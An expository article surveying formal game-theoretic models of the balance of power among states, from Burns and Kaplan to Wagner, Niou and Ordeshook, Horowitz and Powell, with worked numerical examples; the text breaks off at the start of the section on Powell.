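# Balance of power among three or more roughly equal states: when a balanced allocation of resources exists, and why a hegemon rules it out

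## What a balance of power is, and what a formal model of it assumes

The balance of power is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international relations. States have no government above them to enforce agreements or punish attacks, a condition that scholars call anarchy. Only the strength of other states stops a powerful state from dictating to them. Balance-of-power theorists hold that states therefore tend to check whichever state is growing strongest, by building up their own forces or by allying against it.

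David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power*, traced the practice to ancient Greece. Athens backed Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won a great victory at Leuctra, then immediately switched to the losing side. The Athenians said they acted out of generosity, but Hume thought they feared the winners. Rome's neighbours, by contrast, let it subdue them one after another, and some, such as Rhodes, fought on its side. Hiero of Syracuse was the only ruler in Roman history whom Hume credited with understanding the principle. Although he was an ally of Rome, Hiero sent help to Carthage so that no single power would remain without a rival.

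The modern version comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz assumed only that states live under anarchy, that they are alike in function and differ only in capability, and that each wants at least to survive. He concluded that balances of power tend to form whether or not any state tries to create one, and even if every state would prefer to dominate the rest. A government that arms because its neighbour has armed is thinking about its own safety, but many such decisions together produce a balance. Hume had similarly noticed that when the Greeks changed sides, the effects were alike whether they acted from envy or from calculation.

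Many scholars reject the claim. A state sometimes joins a stronger neighbour (bandwagoning) or leaves others to oppose it (buck-passing). *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, found strong grounds in them for doubting that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

A formal model cannot settle that dispute, because it contains no history, but it can show whether premises as minimal as Waltz's imply any particular behaviour. Bülent Özgüler posed the problem this way in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (2013). Özgüler pointed out that an affirmative answer would only remove some doubts about the theory's consistency, not show that the theory is true.

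### Three meanings of "balance"

Writers on the subject use the word "balance" for at least three different things.

One meaning of "balance of power" is a roughly equal distribution of strength among states or the camps they form. Such a balance can arise without anyone intending it. Hume thought that the small size of the Greek republics and the difficulty of sieges would have secured a balance in Greece even if nobody had worked for it.

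"Balance" can also mean a policy of opposing the strongest state. For centuries, British governments tried to stop any one power from controlling the European continent, and people called this a balance-of-power policy whether or not it succeeded. Such a policy can fail completely. The orator Demosthenes saw the danger from Macedon early and organized a confederacy under Athens to stop it, but Macedon defeated the confederacy at Chaeronea.

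In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, the corresponding word is "equilibrium", which means an outcome that no state can improve on by acting alone. The states do not have to be equal, so a weak state that has already done everything it can against a strong one may be in equilibrium.

Evidence about one of these is not necessarily evidence about another. Historical evidence that states often failed to oppose a rising power weakens the claim about policy, but strength may still have evened out for other reasons. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* makes a related distinction between balance-of-power theory, theories of how power comes to be in balance, and theories of balancing as an activity.

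### The parts of the model

Özgüler's model has two or more states, each with a *resource*, a positive number that stands for all the strength the state can direct against others. This excludes whatever the state consumes at home.

Özgüler admits that such a number is hard to arrive at. Nuclear weapons mainly deter, so it is unclear how much they should add. It is also not obvious which border mobile forces should count towards, since a fighter plane based in central Anatolia can reach any of Turkey's borders in less than two hours. Özgüler suggests converting everything into man-hours. If an hour of an aircraft's work equals 1,000 man-hours, an aircraft that spends two hours a day on each of two fronts adds 2,000 man-hours a day to each.

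Applying the model seems to require more than the rank order of the resources, which Özgüler claims is enough. Three states with resources of 5, 3 and 3 have the same rank order as three states with 7, 3 and 3, but the largest state has more than the other two combined only in the second case. Much of the theory depends on that difference.

Each state divides its whole resource among the other states, and this division is its *allocation*. State i directs a nonnegative amount a(i,j) at each other state j, and these amounts add up to state i's resource. This resembles the Colonel Blotto game, a standard problem in which two commanders spread troops over several battlefields, but here the battlefields are the other players.

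The model makes two strong assumptions. A state cannot keep any resources back, and it treats every other state as a potential rival, regardless of distance, friendship or the temperament of foreign leaders. Resources also stay fixed, so Özgüler offers the model for peacetime and not for crises. Real governments divide their resources in a roughly similar way. The United States divides its military responsibilities among six geographical regions, and foreign ministries have departments for different parts of the world. A country with few neighbours may not need to station forces this way, but according to Özgüler it must at least plan for several challenges at once.

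The *margin* of state i against state j is what i directs at j minus what j directs at i:

margin of i against j = a(i,j) − a(j,i)

Özgüler calls this quantity bilateral security. If it is positive, i is secure against j. The margin of j against i is the same number with the opposite sign, so j is then insecure against i. A state's margins add up to its own resource minus everything the other states direct at it. A *balanced allocation* is a set of allocations, one for each state, in which every margin is zero. The two states on each front are then equally strong there, though their total resources may differ.

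One state might be content as long as none of its margins is negative, while another might want its smallest margin to be as large as possible. A *payoff* is a rule that turns a state's margins into a single number, which is higher for outcomes the state prefers. A state's *best response* is the allocation that yields the highest number if the other states' allocations stay fixed.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of allocations in which every state is making a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its own allocation alone. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), he assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. The same assumption applies to the states here, so they cannot sign treaties or pool their forces. If two of them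 direct all their resources at a third, each has made that choice independently.

Suppose two states each have a resource of 10. Each has only one rival, so each directs all 10 at the other. Both margins are zero, and the allocation is balanced. Özgüler compares this to two men pushing against each other with all their strength.

If the second state's resource falls to 7, the first state's margin is 3 and the second's is −3. This is still a Nash equilibrium because neither state has any other allocation available. Even if the rules let the second state hold back one unit, doing so would lower its margin to −4, so directing all 7 at its rival would remain its best response. The game therefore has an equilibrium but no balanced allocation, which with two states requires exactly equal resources.

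A two-state system is a poor guide to larger ones because neither state has to choose where to direct its resources. With three or more states, each must decide how much to direct at each of the others, and even states with unequal resources may be able to match what each rival directs at them. Özgüler, Güner and Alemdar proved in 1998 that a balanced allocation exists exactly when no state holds more than half of all resources.

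### Hegemons and superpowers

In these models, a *hegemon* is a state with more resources than all the other states in the system combined. This is much stricter than the meaning in everyday political writing, where a hegemon is a dominant or leading state. Equivalently, a hegemon holds more than half the total, since r > T − r means 2r > T, where r is the state's resources and T is the total. A *near-hegemon* holds exactly half.

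With two states, any advantage makes the stronger one a hegemon, and two equal states are both near-hegemons. Becoming a hegemon is far harder in a larger system. In one of Özgüler's examples, four states have resources of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. To be a hegemon, the strongest would need more than 2.4, the total held by the other three.

Calling a state the strongest, or a superpower, therefore claims much less than calling it a hegemon. Özgüler defines a superpower as a state with far more resources than the next strongest, whereas a hegemon could match the resources of all other states combined and still have some left over. Özgüler doubts that any power in history could comfortably claim this. In Özgüler's view, the United States does not meet this standard, and isolation alone would leave it with little power if every other country united against it.

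Military spending gives a rough idea of how far the United States is from having more resources than all other countries combined. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), put American spending in 2025 at $954 billion, 2.8 times China's and 33 per cent of the world total of $2,887 billion. All other countries together spent about $1,933 billion, so the United States would have had to spend slightly more than twice as much to overtake them. Spending is an imperfect measure of the model's resource because it covers one year's outlay, not the weapons and skills a country has accumulated, and because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor.

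Much also depends on which states belong to the system. The shares below follow from SIPRI's totals.

| States counted | Total spending in 2025 | US share |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | $2,887 billion | 33% |
| Ten largest spenders | $2,072 billion | 46% |
| Five largest spenders | $1,686 billion | 57% |
| The Americas | $1,065 billion | 90% |

By this measure, the United States is a hegemon if the system consists of the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India. It is no longer one if the system also includes the next five spenders (Britain, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, France and Japan). Leaving out small states can change whether the leader counts as a hegemon, even though each of them looks negligible beside it.

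The definition also concerns single states. Özgüler calls a group of states that together hold more than half the total a *hegemonic alliance*. The 32 members of NATO, which accounted for 55 per cent of world military spending in 2025, would be one. Every system of three or more states contains such a group, even when all the states are equal. For example, any two of three equal states hold two thirds of the total. A hegemonic alliance does not rule out a balanced allocation.

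### Three meanings of "stable"

"Stable" is as ambiguous as "balance". It can mean only that an equilibrium exists, or it can mean that states return to the equilibrium or stay close to it after a small shock. In the models of the 1980s, where coalitions can seize what other states own, a system is stable if no state is eliminated.

The two-state example shows how these meanings differ. When both states have 10 units, a balanced equilibrium exists. If the first state gains one more unit, both states still exist, but the balance disappears and the second state has no allocation that would restore it. In larger systems too, Özgüler considers a balanced allocation very frail, because every margin is exactly zero and the slightest change in the allocations leaves some state insecure.

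When the resources are 10 and 7, the equilibrium is robust in a way that the balanced one was not, because a small change in either resource alters the margins slightly and leaves the first state ahead. Özgüler's model contains no war or conquest, so it doesn't determine whether the second state survives with a margin of −3. Determining which states survive requires a model in which they can take resources from one another.

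## 1957 to 1964: Burns's equal powers and the first attempts at a theory

In the 1950s, a few political scientists began to reason about imaginary worlds of several great powers, much as economists reason about imaginary markets. They tried to work out how many powers such a world needed, and how similar in strength the powers had to be, for it to stay divided among them, but they had no model that could show which states would survive.

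Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, published one of the earliest of these theories in *From Balance to Deterrence* (1957). He took his approach and much of his terminology from M. A. Ash, who had published an analysis of power in 1951. Burns wanted to know how a balance of power works and how nuclear missiles would affect it.

### Burns's imaginary Powers

Burns started with a simple world of three Powers, Red, Yellow and Blue, and compared it to competition between firms. He noted that the comparison would be complete only if Red competed with Yellow for a market that Blue could not enter. He also described a diagram with separate points for total alliance, total opposition and total indifference, so that two Powers could be partly allied or partly opposed.

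Burns stated his conclusions as at least fifteen numbered principles. They apply to rational Powers, by which he meant only that a Power's aims and estimates contain no gaps or contradictions, whether or not those aims are moral. He wrote that the owner of a firm would have rational grounds for attempting a monopoly if he were sure of not permanently losing capital. Burns admitted that most real governments are not rational in this sense, but he thought the theory could still serve as a standard for judging what they do.

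For most of the early part of his analysis, Burns assumed that the Powers are odd in number and equal in strength. He thought that Powers that could easily form two equal alliances would be tempted to do so, a process he called polarization. Four equal Powers can divide two against two, and six can divide three against three. Three equal Powers can only divide two against one, and the most even division of five is three against two.

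The two assumptions depend on each other. If the Powers differ in strength, an odd number of them no longer prevents an even split. For example, five Powers with resources of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 can form two alliances with 6 units each. Models from 2016 onwards give an exact condition for balance between two blocs.

Burns did not think equality made a world safer in general. He wrote that unequal worlds have more ways of restoring their own balance, though only because they give states chances to put pressure on a polarized system and break it up. Elsewhere he imagined a lesser Power coming loose from one bloc and joining the other, with some compensation to secure the consent of both. He had Yugoslavia in mind, although he conceded it had played a more active part than this suggests. Even a very unequal world, though, might come close to polarization if a large, loose alliance faced a small,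 tight one.

A balanced allocation does not require an odd number of states. Suppose four equal states have 6 units each. If all of them are rivals, each can direct 2 units at each of the others. If they form two alliances of two, each can direct 3 units at each of its two enemies and none at its ally. Every margin is zero in both cases, but with two alliances no uncommitted state is left to join the losing side, as Athens did after Leuctra. Burns's worry about even numbers therefore concerns the freedom to change sides, which margins do not measure.

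His assumption of an odd number of equal states rules out an even split, but three of five such states can still combine against the other two, with 18 units against 12. To show that they would not, Burns would need to explain why one of the three would leave the winning side.

### Why missiles would replace balance with deterrence

Burns thought of military forces as directed at particular opponents. He argued that when missiles can reach any target, geography loses its military importance and no two Powers can be wholly indifferent to each other, so their relations lie somewhere between total alliance and total opposition. In a nuclear war, the level of forces a Power allocated against each foe would depend on how many foes it had. This is close to an allocation in Özgüler's model.

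Burns nevertheless expected the new weapons to make it less important for states to match each other's forces. He argued that a single ballistic missile had only a small chance of destroying another missile, but a considerably larger chance of destroying a part of an enemy's economy worth many times the missile's cost. An attacker therefore could not count on disarming its victim, and would be deterred by the terrible damage the victim's surviving missiles could do in return.

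In a balance of power, a state has to worry whenever a rival directs more at it than it directs back. Under deterrence, it can tolerate a large negative margin as long as enough of its missiles would survive. Burns quoted the physicist E. W. Titterton, who wrote that deterrence needs enough atomic weapons to defeat an enemy once, however many the enemy has.

The article contained an arithmetic mistake, which Burns corrected in his footnotes with the help of W. A. O'N. Waugh of Canberra University College. Burns had used the expected number of hits. If each missile had a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying a launching site, his formula implied that 100 missiles per site would be sure to destroy every site. But some sites would be hit more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given site survives 100 such missiles is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

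Waugh supposed that the attacker aims m missiles at each of V sites, and that every surviving site then fires one missile at a different city. Let P(h) be the chance that an attacking missile destroys its target, and P(c) the chance that a missile fired in reprisal hits its city. The expected number of cities hit is then:

V × (1 − P(h))^m × P(c)

In the article's example, the aggressor fires 50,000 missiles, 100 at each of 500 sites. Each missile has a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying its target, so about 183 sites would survive, whereas by Burns's original reasoning none would. Waugh calculated that the aggressor should expect about 116 hits on its cities, with a probability of more than 99.7 per cent that the number would exceed 88. To reduce the expected hits to 3, the aggressor would have to aim about 455 missiles at each site, or about 230,000 in all.

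This correction strengthened Burns's case. In Principles 13 to 15, he had argued that alliances might eventually return among the deterrent Powers, and that the world might then polarize and finally revert to a balance of power. He expected these tendencies because several aggressors can share the work of a first strike, so the more deterrent Powers there are, the smaller the lead each aggressor needs. That general point still held after the correction, but Burns now thought the tendencies much weaker and slower than he had supposed. He also expected expensive electronics to keep most countries from acquiring a deterrent, while these principles would begin to apply only when there were scores of deterrent Powers.

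The argument depends on missiles being bad at destroying other missiles. In 1957, Burns already knew of homing devices that might make missiles better at this, and of planned defences that might stop some of them. He assumed that these developments would arrive together and roughly cancel out. He was less confident about weapons that nobody had yet conceived. If military planners came to expect too many such weapons, he wrote, they could no longer plan, and would presumably recommend either an immediate attack or a complete understanding with the enemy. In *Prospects for a General Theory of International Relations*, Burns (1961) criticized his earlier work for taking too little account of the particular circumstances that constrain or help states.

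### Kaplan's rules and a game for human players

The American political scientist Morton Kaplan attempted a broader theory in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957). He described six types of international system, including the "balance of power" system, and tied each to how states behave in it. In *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961), he linked the essential rules of the balance-of-power system to the presence of at least five essential actors, or major states.

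Kaplan's theory deals with how states increase their capabilities, how far they limit their objectives in war, and when they form a coalition against a state with supranational ambitions. Alliances have to be short-lived and follow immediate interests. Kaplan expected that if something persistently prevented states from changing partners, other features of the system would change too, such as the number of major states or how far they limited their aims. He saw the right kind of shifting between alliances at the Congress of Vienna, where the European powers negotiated a settlement after the Napoleonic Wars. He did not claim to predict which states would join which alliance.

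Kaplan and Burns both feared rigid alliances, but Kaplan's minimum of five states is not a theorem. He had not proved that rational states would behave as his theory required, and in 1961 he acknowledged that no existing game model led to that conclusion. Wagner (1986) did build such a model in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, and found that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number.

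Kaplan's difficulty was partly a lack of computing power. To find the best strategy, a computer would have had to consider every strategy and counterstrategy for every possible division of the spoils. In *Theoretical Analysis of the "Balance of Power"*, Kaplan, Burns and Quandt (1960) instead devised a simplified game for human players. They called it a "table-stakes" game, after the poker rule that players can bet only what they have in front of them. They assumed that people would ignore the least promising strategies from the start, and that repeated play would eliminate other bad ones until only equilibrium strategies were left.

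According to Burns, the game's rules distinguished nuclear from non-nuclear forces and long-range from short-range ones, and allowed the relative value of weapons to change. Experimenters could vary the number of players, their strength and their rate of economic growth, or raise the reward for attempting hegemony. But by 1961 nobody had used the game systematically.

Kaplan recognized that even a long series of games would have left a problem, because there might be no best way to play. Players might then keep a balance going out of custom, or because none of them had noticed a winning move. Kaplan thought the same could be true of real states, and that a system might last for as long as nobody knew how to overturn it.

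Kaplan's theory was also hard to test against history. Britain increased its armaments in the 1930s under Stanley Baldwin, but by far too little to stop Germany, so scholars could disagree about whether it was following the rule to increase its capabilities. Kaplan warned that his theory could be fudged to explain almost any set of facts. Healy and Stein (1973), in *The Balance of Power in International History*, later tried to narrow such ideas to seven testable propositions taken from Burns, Kaplan and several other writers.

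### Deutsch and Singer on divided attention

In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Karl Deutsch of Yale and J. David Singer of Michigan argued that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from bipolarity, where two powers dominate, towards multipolarity, where more than two do. Their explanation of why the number of states should matter did not depend on any rules of conduct.

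Deutsch and Singer defined stability more broadly than most later modelers did. They defined it as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, that no single nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that no large-scale war breaks out. A system could therefore meet one of these conditions and fail another, for instance if its members fought a large-scale war to prevent one state from dominating.

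*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman 1984) summarizes their two reasons for expecting more powers to mean less war. First, when there are only two sides, every dispute sets the same opponents against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, a state's opponent on one issue may be its ally on the next, which makes lasting hatred less likely. Second, a state has to divide its attention among more rivals, which makes it harder to sustain the kind of arms race Lewis Fry Richardson studied, in which each side arms in response to the other.

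A system of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a state divides its attention equally among the others, each receives a share of 1/(n − 1). A careful government would also have to watch the relationships among the other states (counted in the last column below).

| States | Pairs | Share of attention for each rival | Relationships among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 |
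| 5 | 10 | 25% | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 21 |

Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it starts to behave in ways that lead to armed conflict. Suppose that the minimum is 20 per cent and that each state divides its attention equally among the others. Each rival then receives more than the minimum in a system of three or five states, but less in a system of eight, so none of the 28 pairs in the larger system should move towards war.

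This argument depends mainly on the minimum. If the risk of war in each pair were proportional to the share of attention, the total risk over all pairs would be proportional to n/2. It would rise from 1.5 with three states to 2.5 with five and 4 with eight, because the number of pairs grows faster than the share shrinks. More powers therefore mean less war only if the risk in a pair falls more steeply than hostile attention does. If the risk depends on the square of the share, for example, the total falls from 0.75 with three states to 0.63 with five and 0.57 with eight.

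Real states also don't divide their attention equally. In a system of eight, a government could give 40 per cent of its attention to one rival and 10 per cent to each of the other six. The rivalry most likely to lead to war would then receive well over the 20 per cent minimum. Deutsch and Singer noted that their argument left out radical changes in the number or effectiveness of weapons. This is a serious gap if Burns was right about missiles, since a state might need only a small part of its forces to destroy a rival.

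Deutsch and Singer's argument also does not follow from the margins in Özgüler's model. Their claim is about how much two states direct at each other, whether or not the amounts match. If three states have 12 units each and divide them equally among their rivals, each directs 6 at each rival. With five such states, each directs only 3 at each rival, but every margin is still zero.

### Waltz's reply

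Kenneth Waltz defended the opposite view in articles of 1964 and 1967. He agreed that a state with more rivals gives less attention to each. But a state also uses attention to understand what its rivals can do and what they intend. In Wayman's summary of the debate, Waltz thought divided attention leads to miscalculation and so makes war more likely. The last column of the table supports him. A state has one relationship between other states to follow in a system of three and 21 in a system of eight, and a change in any of them could bring it a new enemy.

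Deutsch and Singer argue that a state short of attention fails to build up a quarrel, whereas Waltz argues that it overlooks or misjudges a danger. Both can happen at once, and we can't tell from the number of states alone which effect is larger.

Waltz used the Cold War as his example of a stable bipolar system. The United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deterred both from starting one. Both were strong enough to restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. By contrast, Germany's leaders in 1914 felt surrounded and had only one ally among the European powers, Austria-Hungary, so they gave it a free hand against Serbia, and a local dispute grew into a world war.

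The Cold War is weak evidence about how the number of powers affects stability, though, because nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time as bipolarity, and Burns would have attributed the stability to the weapons.

Wayman thought that the two sides were partly talking about different things. Power can be concentrated in two states or spread over more, and friendships between states can form two hostile camps or a looser pattern. In the Second World War, for instance, several great powers fought in two camps. By the early 1970s, Europe still had two dominant powers, but the camps had begun to loosen. Wayman expected wars to be larger when power is spread out and more frequent when states form two camps. In data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, he found support for both claims in the twentieth century but only for the claim about power in the nineteenth. He called parts of the analysis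 ambiguous.

Burns wanted to exclude the case in which an even number of equal Powers polarizes. If Wayman is right, that case combines the two dangerous conditions, because power is spread out while the states are divided into opposing blocs.

In all of these arguments the number of states is fixed, but in practice it can change. Deutsch and Singer conceded that even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, although they expected tight bipolar systems to be much less stable over any period. As evidence that states disappear, they cited Arnold Toynbee's account of Italy, where the number of city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 by 1527.

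## From 1986: models in which coalitions seize or transfer resources

In the 1980s, several political scientists built models in which states can take resources from one another. A state can grow, shrink or disappear, as most of the Italian city-states did, so the model determines how many states are left. States choose whom to join and whom to attack, and do not have to divide their forces among all their rivals.

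In these models, a group with more than half of all resources is a winning coalition, or equivalently a hegemonic alliance. Every system of three or more states contains such a group, which could attack the rest and win. The models therefore have to explain why any weaker state survives.

### Wagner's game

In Wagner's game, states move in sequence, and each knows the previous moves when it chooses. They direct their resources at targets, as in Özgüler's model, but an attack can change how much each state owns. If two states attack a third and the victim directs its forces at only one of them, the other attacker is unopposed and gradually absorbs the victim's resources. States can retarget their forces during the attack, but this takes time.

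Suppose A, B and C have 5, 4 and 3 units, and A and B attack C. C resists A, which leaves B unopposed. If B absorbed everything C has, it would hold 7 of the 12 units and could then conquer A. To prevent this, A has to stop attacking C and turn on B before B holds more than 6. A and C together can then match B, so C survives, even though protecting C was never A's aim.

How much C has left depends on how fast B absorbs resources and how long A takes to retarget. If B absorbs one unit a month and A needs a month to retarget, A must begin when B reaches 5 units. By the time A is ready, B has 6 units and C has 1. If A could retarget instantly, it could wait until B reached 6. Wagner considered these particular assumptions somewhat artificial, but his general point was that victims often stay independent because their attackers cannot stop each other from taking too large a share. He suggested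 that the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany might be an example.

Wagner concluded that conflict of interest promotes stability, by which he meant the survival of every state. In a constant-sum system, where total resources are fixed, whatever one attacker gains is unavailable to its partner, so each has a strong reason to watch the other.

It also explains why binding agreements can make a system less stable. If A and B could sign an enforceable treaty giving A one of C's units and B the other two, C would disappear, and A and B would each have 6 units and no need to fear the other. William Riker had assumed in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that states could enforce such agreements, and Wagner thought this assumption was the mistake in Riker's theory. Here the ability to make binding agreements removes C's best protection, which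 is A and B's fear of each other, whereas much of the literature on international cooperation treats that ability as a source of order.

Wagner showed that constant-sum systems with two, three, four or five states can be stable. Three is the most stable number because the condition that protects every state is so easy to meet. Two states are both safe only if they are exactly equal, but three are all safe as long as none has more than half of the resources. Any two can then hold off the third, so a state under attack is useful to one of the others as an ally.

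A fourth state can be useless as a coalition partner. Suppose four states have 4, 4, 3 and 1 units of resources. A winning coalition needs more than 6 of the 12 units. Any two of the three larger states have enough, and none of them can reach a majority with only the smallest. They can let it disappear without losing a partner they might need later. Some of the five major states that Kaplan thought necessary may therefore be dispensable.

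Survival does not imply peace, since in the example above C survives a war in which it loses two thirds of its resources. Wagner also looked for distributions of power under which no state would attack. He found at least one in each type of system, and the more stable ones are unequal. These unequal distributions are either bipolar or multipolar, and each type has some of the properties that earlier writers had attributed to it.

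To see how inequality can help, suppose the three states have 6, 4 and 2 units. If the strongest attacks, the other two can match it exactly. If it joins one of them against the other, it cannot gain anything without passing half of the total, and it could then defeat its partner. The two weaker states cannot defeat it either, so no state has an attack worth making. With 5, 4 and 3 units, however, the two stronger states could both gain from attacking the weakest without either passing half of the total.

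*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues from history that systems with three great powers are more warlike than systems with two or with many. It examines three such systems, including the Three Kingdoms of third-century China, and finds that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. Wagner's theory is compatible with frequent wars and leads us to expect that alliance. But the study also argues that when one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. In Wagner's game, each of them should stop before the other becomes too strong. A race endangers the declining power because whichever attacker stops first may leave the rest to the other.

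### Niou and Ordeshook on survival and resources

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a similar theory at about the same time. Earlier attempts to apply cooperative game theory, which studies the coalitions players form and how they divide the gains, had done little to clarify the balance of power. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assumed that leaders want as many resources as they can get without endangering their countries' survival. A state will therefore refuse to join a profitable attack if success would leave it at the mercy of its partner.

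They distinguished *system stability*, in which every state can guarantee its survival, from *resource stability*, in which every state can also guarantee that it keeps its present resources. Van Belle, who later tested such theories with people playing a seven-player simulation over the internet, described a resource-stable system as frozen (*Balance of Power and System Stability*, 1998). If no resources can change hands, no state can fall to zero, so resource stability implies system stability. The reverse is not true, because states can gain and lose resources for a long time without any disappearing.

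A state's survival depends on whether it is *essential*, meaning that at least one winning coalition would stop winning if the state left. In the system of 5, 4 and 3, every pair is a winning coalition and neither partner could win alone, so all three states are essential. So are any three states when none holds more than half of the total. In the system of 4, 4, 3 and 1, the smallest state is inessential, and the others can eliminate it.

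With four states and no hegemon, the weakest state is essential exactly when it and the strongest together hold at least half of all resources. If the states have 5, 3, 3 and 1 units, the weakest is essential because it and the strongest hold 6 of the 12 units. The two middle states hold the other 6 and need the weakest for a majority. If the states have 4, 4, 3 and 1 units, the strongest and weakest together hold only 5, so the weakest is not essential. The weakest state has 1 unit in both systems, so its safety depends on how the other three divide the remaining 11.

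### How a threatened state buys safety

An essential state can still lose resources. Suppose again that A, B and C have 5, 4 and 3 units, and that A and B threaten to divide C between them. Neither can safely let the other have more than 6, half of the total. C's 3 units are just enough to bring both to that limit, so A and B threaten to change the distribution from 5, 4 and 3 to 6, 6 and 0.

C can make A a better offer by transferring 1 unit to it at once, which brings A to 6, half the total, without a war. A would gain no more by joining the attack, because B would never help it to more than half. Once A accepts, B has nobody to attack with, and C survives with 2 units. C could give units to B instead, but that would take 2 units and leave C with only 1. A threatened state therefore does best to transfer resources to the stronger attacker, as long as that attacker has less than half.

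The resulting distribution is 6, 4 and 2. As in Wagner's game, no state has an attack worth making. B and C together cannot defeat A, and neither will help A gain more than half. A would not fight so that its partner could take everything, because A would gain nothing. The distribution therefore stays the same when one state has exactly half.

If A obtained even slightly more than half of the resources, it would no longer need anybody's consent. With 7 of 12 units, A could defeat B and C even if they fought together, and only one state would remain. C must therefore stop transferring resources to A once A has exactly half, and A cannot demand more, because B and C would unite against any attempt to take more while they could still resist. The table below shows what happens to three states that share 12 units.

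| Resources | Can every state survive? | Can resources still change hands? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5, 4, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 4, 2 | Yes | No |
| 7, 3, 2 | No | Yes, the strongest takes everything |

Resources can still change hands when three states are equal. If two of them threaten the third, it can give 2 of its 4 units to one of the two, which produces the same 6, 4 and 2. A balanced allocation exists in the first three rows of the table because none of them contains a hegemon. The two kinds of model share the threshold of one half, but a balanced allocation may exist in a system where a coalition could still seize resources.

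The outcome also depends on who can react to the payment. Wagner credited Niou and the game theorist Robert Powell with separately pointing out that a victim in his own game would lose less by making such a transfer. He replied that this works only if the excluded attacker cannot respond. If B learns of C's offer to A before C hands over the unit, B can make a counter-offer, and both B and C then prefer to join against A. Transfers of territory or weapons usually take time and rivals often hear of them, so Wagner's objection is serious, although a secret agreement might avoid it.

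The term "payment" is also problematic because much of the resource in these models, such as a population's skills, is harder for a government to give away than money or a province. The theory treats resources as infinitely divisible, so C can give A exactly the amount needed. If C could transfer only a fortress worth 2 units, the transfer would make A a hegemon, and C would then fall to A.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, recast the theory as a noncooperative game, in which nothing outside the game enforces agreements between states. They again found conditions under which a balance of power ensures every state's sovereignty. They compared their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics and claimed only that there is at least one anarchic world in which every state stays sovereign, which is enough to refute the claim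 that anarchy must lead to conquest.

### Unequal growth and preventive war

*The Balance of Power Stability in International Systems* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989) extended the theory to growing resources, preventive war, the costs of war and geography. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later.

If all states grow at the same rate, their shares stay the same, and so does the balance of power. But suppose that A, B and C start with 5, 4 and 3 units, and that A grows by 10 per cent a year while B and C grow by 2 per cent. After four years, A has about 7.3 units and the other two have about 7.6 between them. After five years, A has about 8.1 and they have about 7.7. B and C together can therefore still defeat A after four years, but not after five.

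They therefore have a reason to attack A before it gains a majority, even if it has done nothing but grow. A could promise not to use its future majority against them, or to hand over enough each year to stay below half, but nobody could make it keep either promise once it had a majority. Transferring resources immediately would only postpone the problem, because A would keep growing faster than the others.

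B and C would still have no reason to destroy A. If only the two of them remained, both would be safe only if they had exactly equal resources. They do better to weaken A but let it survive, so that each has a partner against the other. B and C also have to weigh the certain losses of war now against the danger of conquest later, and each would like the other to bear most of those losses.

The distribution that is most secure when resources are fixed becomes the most fragile when they grow unequally. Starting from 6, 4 and 2, one year at the same growth rates gives A 6.6 units against about 6.1 for B and C combined. B and C have no time to prepare a preventive war, and even on the first day they could match A but not defeat it. It would therefore be a serious mistake for a state to seek safety by bringing a fast-growing neighbour to exactly half of the total resources.

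Geography can also prevent a state from reaching the partner it needs. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose found a fundamental conflict between the roles of the balancer, a state that can support either side, and the central power, which lies in the middle of the system.

### Horowitz's stronger guarantees

In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, an essential state survives but may have to give up resources to do so, while an inessential state is not guaranteed to survive. Horowitz (2001) argued in *The Balance of Power* that the balance-of-power mechanism protects states better than this theory implies.

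Horowitz used two assumptions about the coalitions that can deter an attack. Under the stronger one, every threatened country must be able to serve as a crucial partner in deterring any threat. All members of minimum winning coalitions (those that need every member to win) are then guaranteed to keep all their resources. In the system of 5, 4 and 3, this would protect all three states, so C would not have to give anything to A.

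The weaker, traditional assumption requires only that some coalition is available to deter any threat. Horowitz found that even countries outside the minimum winning coalitions are protected under this assumption. In the system of 4, 4, 3 and 1, the smallest state would keep its unit. Other states do not need its forces, but they may want to prevent an attack on it to keep the attackers from growing.

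These are very strong conclusions, and they follow from assuming that a suitable coalition is available whenever a threat appears. Horowitz did not claim that this is always true, and listed several things that can make the mechanism fail:

- Leaders who enjoy taking risks may attack when they are uncertain how others will respond.
- Leaders who are very averse to conflict may not help a victim in time.
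- Technology may favour the attacker, or economic growth may change the distribution of resources.
- Technological or political obstacles may prevent states from changing allies and rivals.

These failures can also interact. For instance, a slow alliance is much more dangerous when an attacker can win quickly. Horowitz therefore thought researchers should ask which of these factors matter most in practice. This question is more useful than whether balances of power "work", since the formal result already shows that they do under the right conditions.

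### Powell's doubts about balancing

Robert Powell questioned the link between equal power and peace. In the model in his 1996 paper, *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, two states bargain over territory, and either can go to war instead of accepting an offer. The danger of war depends on the difference between what a state has and what it could expect to get by fighting.
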